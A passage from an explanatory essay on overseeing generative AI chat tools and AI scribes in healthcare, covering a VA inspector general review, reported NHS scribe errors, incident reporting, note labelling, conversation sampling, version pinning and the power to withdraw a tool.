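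A general chat tool makes this harder still, because its users can give it a new function by typing a sentence. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health service for veterans, gave its staff two such tools for work that could involve patient information: VA GPT, which the department had built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* examines how staff used them. The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), published it on 11 June 2026.

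Two employees had made an app in which colleagues could share their prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts (59%) as clinical. Staff had written 56 of these to draft clinical notes, 17 to summarise information and six for other purposes. The clinical share of all use could be higher or lower than 59%, because people chose which prompts to share and colleagues might have used some far more often than others.

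The department had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools. A discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, which suggests strong interest but does not show how many used it to treat patients. The teams that promoted the tools gave staff general training and tips on writing prompts, but nobody centrally checked the prompts or what they produced.

The VA was also piloting a dedicated AI scribe, which it classed as high-impact under memorandum M-25-21. It did not class either chat tool as high-impact, even though most of the clinical prompts were for work similar to the scribe's. The memorandum's safeguards, such as testing before launch and continued monitoring, therefore did not apply to the chat tools.

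The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. VA OIG calls the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while these tools write something new, such as an entry for a patient's record. At the time, neither tool could search the web, so their knowledge was out of date. The VA has since switched on web search in Copilot Chat. This may make its answers more current, but it also adds a new source of errors, so the change would be a good reason to test the tool again.

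The leaders' other reason was speed. One told the inspectors that federal guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Memorandum M-25-21 does tell agencies to remove needless barriers to innovation, but it also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risks. After the watchdog's first warning, a VA official also told Nextgov that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care (Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*). That safeguard is weaker if the record staff rely on contains an error from the tool.

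The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, then checked its output against the originals. They did not consider this use high-impact because the output was not a principal basis for their decisions.

### Missing records and the department's response

Once a clinician had pasted text from a chat tool into a patient's record, the department could not tell that AI had written it. If the department had later discovered that a popular prompt tended to leave out allergies, it would not have known which notes to correct.

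The VA had a similar gap in its incident reporting system, which it shares with the Department of Defense's health agency. Staff use the system to report medical errors and near misses, and they file about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools caused no errors, because the form did not list AI as a possible cause. A safety manager might record that a patient received the wrong drug without knowing, or writing down, that a chat tool had drafted the note.

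The VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list of causes, but nobody had made a formal decision. The AI teams had not involved the centre when they introduced the tools for clinical use, and the centre's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the VA's digital health office.

The review therefore found a risk to patients and an absence of controls. It documented no injuries, and its error rates came from Asgari and colleagues' study of GPT-4, not from tests of the department's own tools. The tools may have helped many clinicians and harmed nobody, but the department did not have the records to show this.

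Some changes began before the final report. On 15 January, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of a potential risk to patients and the lack of any formal mechanism to track it. The department then gave the patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI. The centre also planned to add an AI category to the next version of the incident system and to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related errors.

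The final report made three recommendations:

| Recommendation | Department's reply | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Define permitted clinical uses, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle | April 2027 |
| Consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools | Agreed | April 2027 |
| Include AI in patient safety monitoring and train staff to report problems | Agreed | April 2027 |

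The department promised guidance on testing before use, continued monitoring, training for particular tasks and penalties for inappropriate use. The commitments are substantial, but the guidance has a target date 15 months after the first warning, and the inspectors did not recommend withdrawing the tools in the meantime.

### Errors that patients notice

In England, some of the evidence about AI scribes has come from patients. In August, the Guardian reported a Healthwatch warning that describes several errors in patients' records. In one case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes this case and three others. One scribe replaced a drug with a similarly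 named one. Another left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These reports of individual errors can't be turned into an error rate because nobody has counted the notes that England's 27 scribes have produced. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes.

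Patients are also an unreliable source of error reports. In Healthwatch's poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians probably did not use one, but some patients may not have been told. A patient who doesn't know about the scribe, or never reads the note, has little chance of catching its mistakes. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI-generated notes did not match what they had meant to say, so the patients a scribe serves worst may also have the most trouble getting errors corrected.

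A systematic audit can measure how often errors occur, which patients' stories can't show. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through their three scribes. Some were recordings of British doctors with actors, some came from an American collection, and the team wrote the rest. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled most disagreements. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that survived this review. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A doctor on the team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample.

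The scribes in this audit had no access to a patient record, which might have supplied names and dates in a real clinic. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. The audit did not measure how many errors a doctor would have corrected before signing, or compare the scribes' notes with doctors' own.

A national investigation may explain how such errors reach patients. On 6 August 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, announced an inquiry into scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* sets out three questions: how scribes have harmed or may harm patients, what the safety risks are, and how people understand who is accountable. HSSIB had found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to rely on. It expects to publish its report in summer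 2027. The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so it may not answer some questions about the GP surgeries in several of the patients' accounts.

### Labels and incident categories

Suppose a hospital learns that its scribe dropped the word "null" from some test results for three weeks. If every note is labeled with the tool's name, version and the date, staff can find the affected notes in minutes. Without labels, they may have to search everything the hospital wrote in that period.

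A scribe connected to the patient record can add the label automatically. Text from chat tools is harder to label because clinicians copy and paste it. The VA could ask them to tick a box, which busy people will sometimes forget, or build a button that transfers the text and adds the label. The button is more reliable if it is easier to use than pasting.

An incident form should record the cause separately from the outcome. If an AI scribe's error leads to the wrong prescription, the report belongs under both medication errors and AI. The form should also record whether the tool invented something, left something out, mixed up two patients, failed to record the visit, or did a task the hospital had excluded, because each problem needs a different remedy. A better microphone can fix a failed recording, but it won't stop a doctor from asking the scribe for a diagnosis.

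Healthwatch England wants the NHS to record AI errors systematically and to encourage patients to report them directly. Delegates at an MHRA workshop suggested a way to report products used outside their intended scope, perhaps similar to how people report security flaws in software (MHRA). Both ideas would probably increase the number of known incidents at first. The VA should expect the same after it adds its new category, and should not take a rise from zero as proof that the tools have become more dangerous.

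### Sampling conversations

Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem. To find problems that no one has noticed, the council can read a random sample of conversations and look for wrong answers and excluded uses. Suppose residents have 5,000 conversations a month and staff read 200. If 1% of conversations ask for an excluded use, the sample has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 18%. For rare uses, software can search every conversation for words such as "appeal" or "visa" and pass the matches to a caseworker.

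At five minutes each, reading 200 conversations takes about 17 hours a month. The loss of privacy may be a bigger problem than the time, because residents mention debts, illnesses and family disputes. The council can remove names before anyone reads the sample, limit who has access, and delete the text after counting the problems. NHS England's team had not solved the privacy problem for its summariser. Clinicians' comments could identify patients or colleagues, and the team needed more time than the project allowed to work out how to handle them.

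Hospitals can also track how much clinicians change a draft before accepting it, a measure NHS England calls edit depth. Fewer edits may mean the tool has improved, or clinicians have come to trust it and stopped checking. Delegates at the workshop called this a "reliance bias paradox".

When reviewers make fewer edits to an AI scribe's notes, the scribe may have improved or the reviewers may be missing more errors. A hospital can check by having a second clinician compare a random sample of approved notes with the recordings. If errors in the approved notes have also fallen, the scribe has probably improved, but if they have risen, the reviewers are probably missing more. The hospital has to keep some recordings for this check that it might otherwise delete for privacy, so it should tell patients and delete the recordings when the check is done.

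### Fixing a version and testing the next one

The simplest protection against unexpected updates is *version pinning*, a contract term or setting that keeps the same model in place until the deployer agrees to change it. Pinning is temporary, because model companies retire old versions, and a pinned model also misses improvements. While the old version is still pinned, the council should run the new one on the same questions without using its answers. Software can compare the income limits in the two sets of answers, and caseworkers can concentrate on the answers that differ.

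Each new version should also be compared with the results from launch. Suppose the adviser starts with a 2% error rate and the council accepts any update that adds less than half a percentage point to it. Five updates that each add 0.4 points would all pass, but together they would double the error rate to 4%. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that delegates at a second workshop were concerned about this kind of gradual change and wanted manufacturers to track it.

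The hospital must also mark the notes the same way each time. In a sample of the scribe notes, Fox and colleagues found errors in 27.8% with one AI reviewer and 54.8% with another, although both had the same strict instructions. A hospital that changed its reviewer between tests might conclude that its scribe was making errors in about twice as many notes when the scribe had not changed. The reviewing model will also be retired one day, so the hospital should keep its old test notes and have the new reviewer mark them again.

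Regulators are working on a formal version of this process, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which updates it may make, how it will test them and what their effects are likely to be. Templeman-Coleman (2026) explains in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* that monitoring can then show when an update is needed and whether it worked. NHS England's team thought such a plan could cover replacing one Claude model with another, but most delegates at the workshop thought a change of model would usually be too significant. The delegates' caution seems right for now, because the team's test used synthetic notes and an uncalibrated judge.

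The British plans would not apply to Class I devices, or to the many scribes that are no longer medical devices. According to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), NHS England's revised guidance on scribes puts more emphasis on monitoring, incident reporting and reassessment when functions change. A hospital that wants a supplier to follow a set plan for updates will probably have to require this in the contract.

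### The power to withdraw a tool

Monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on what it finds. New York kept its chatbot online for almost two years after reporters showed that it gave illegal advice. The council has already named its head of benefits as the person who can switch off the adviser, and its contract should let her do so without the contractor's agreement or a financial penalty.

It is easiest to stop using a tool before people depend on it. One NHS trust abandoned a planned trial of a large American supplier's AI scribe after concerns about whether it met NHS England's requirements (HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off*). Once a tool is in daily use, it may be hard to go back to working without AI, even if returning to an earlier version is simple. The workshop's delegates noted that staffing and routines change around a system (MHRA). If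 the council cuts its telephone team because the adviser handles most enquiries, switching the adviser off will leave residents in a long queue. The council could keep enough trained staff to cover a sudden shutdown, and practise by switching the adviser off for a day each year.

### Whether controls delay useful tools

The VA leaders' concern about delay is reasonable, because if a tool helps clinicians, they go without that help during each month of extra checks. NHS England has said that scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026)). For a doctor with 20 patients, that would be 40 to 60 minutes a day. In the randomised trial at UCLA, the better of two scribes saved less than eight minutes a day, so clinicians may lose much less time to delay than NHS England's figure suggests. They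 would still lose some, and if the official tools are slow to arrive, some clinicians may paste patients' details into personal accounts that nobody monitors.

The argument is strongest against long testing before release, especially for low-risk work. It would make little sense to keep a chat tool from someone drafting a staff newsletter until doctors had checked its clinical summaries. But the VA could have allowed newsletter drafting at once and tested the most popular note-writing prompts first, since its staff had already collected them.

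Speed is a poor reason for leaving out the other controls. The VA could have labelled AI-written notes, added a category to its incident form and invited its patient safety centre to meetings while clinicians were using the tools. These steps take some staff time, and changing the shared incident system also requires another agency's cooperation. Until the new guidance arrives, the VA could at least ask clinicians to add a line to any note that a chat tool helped to write.
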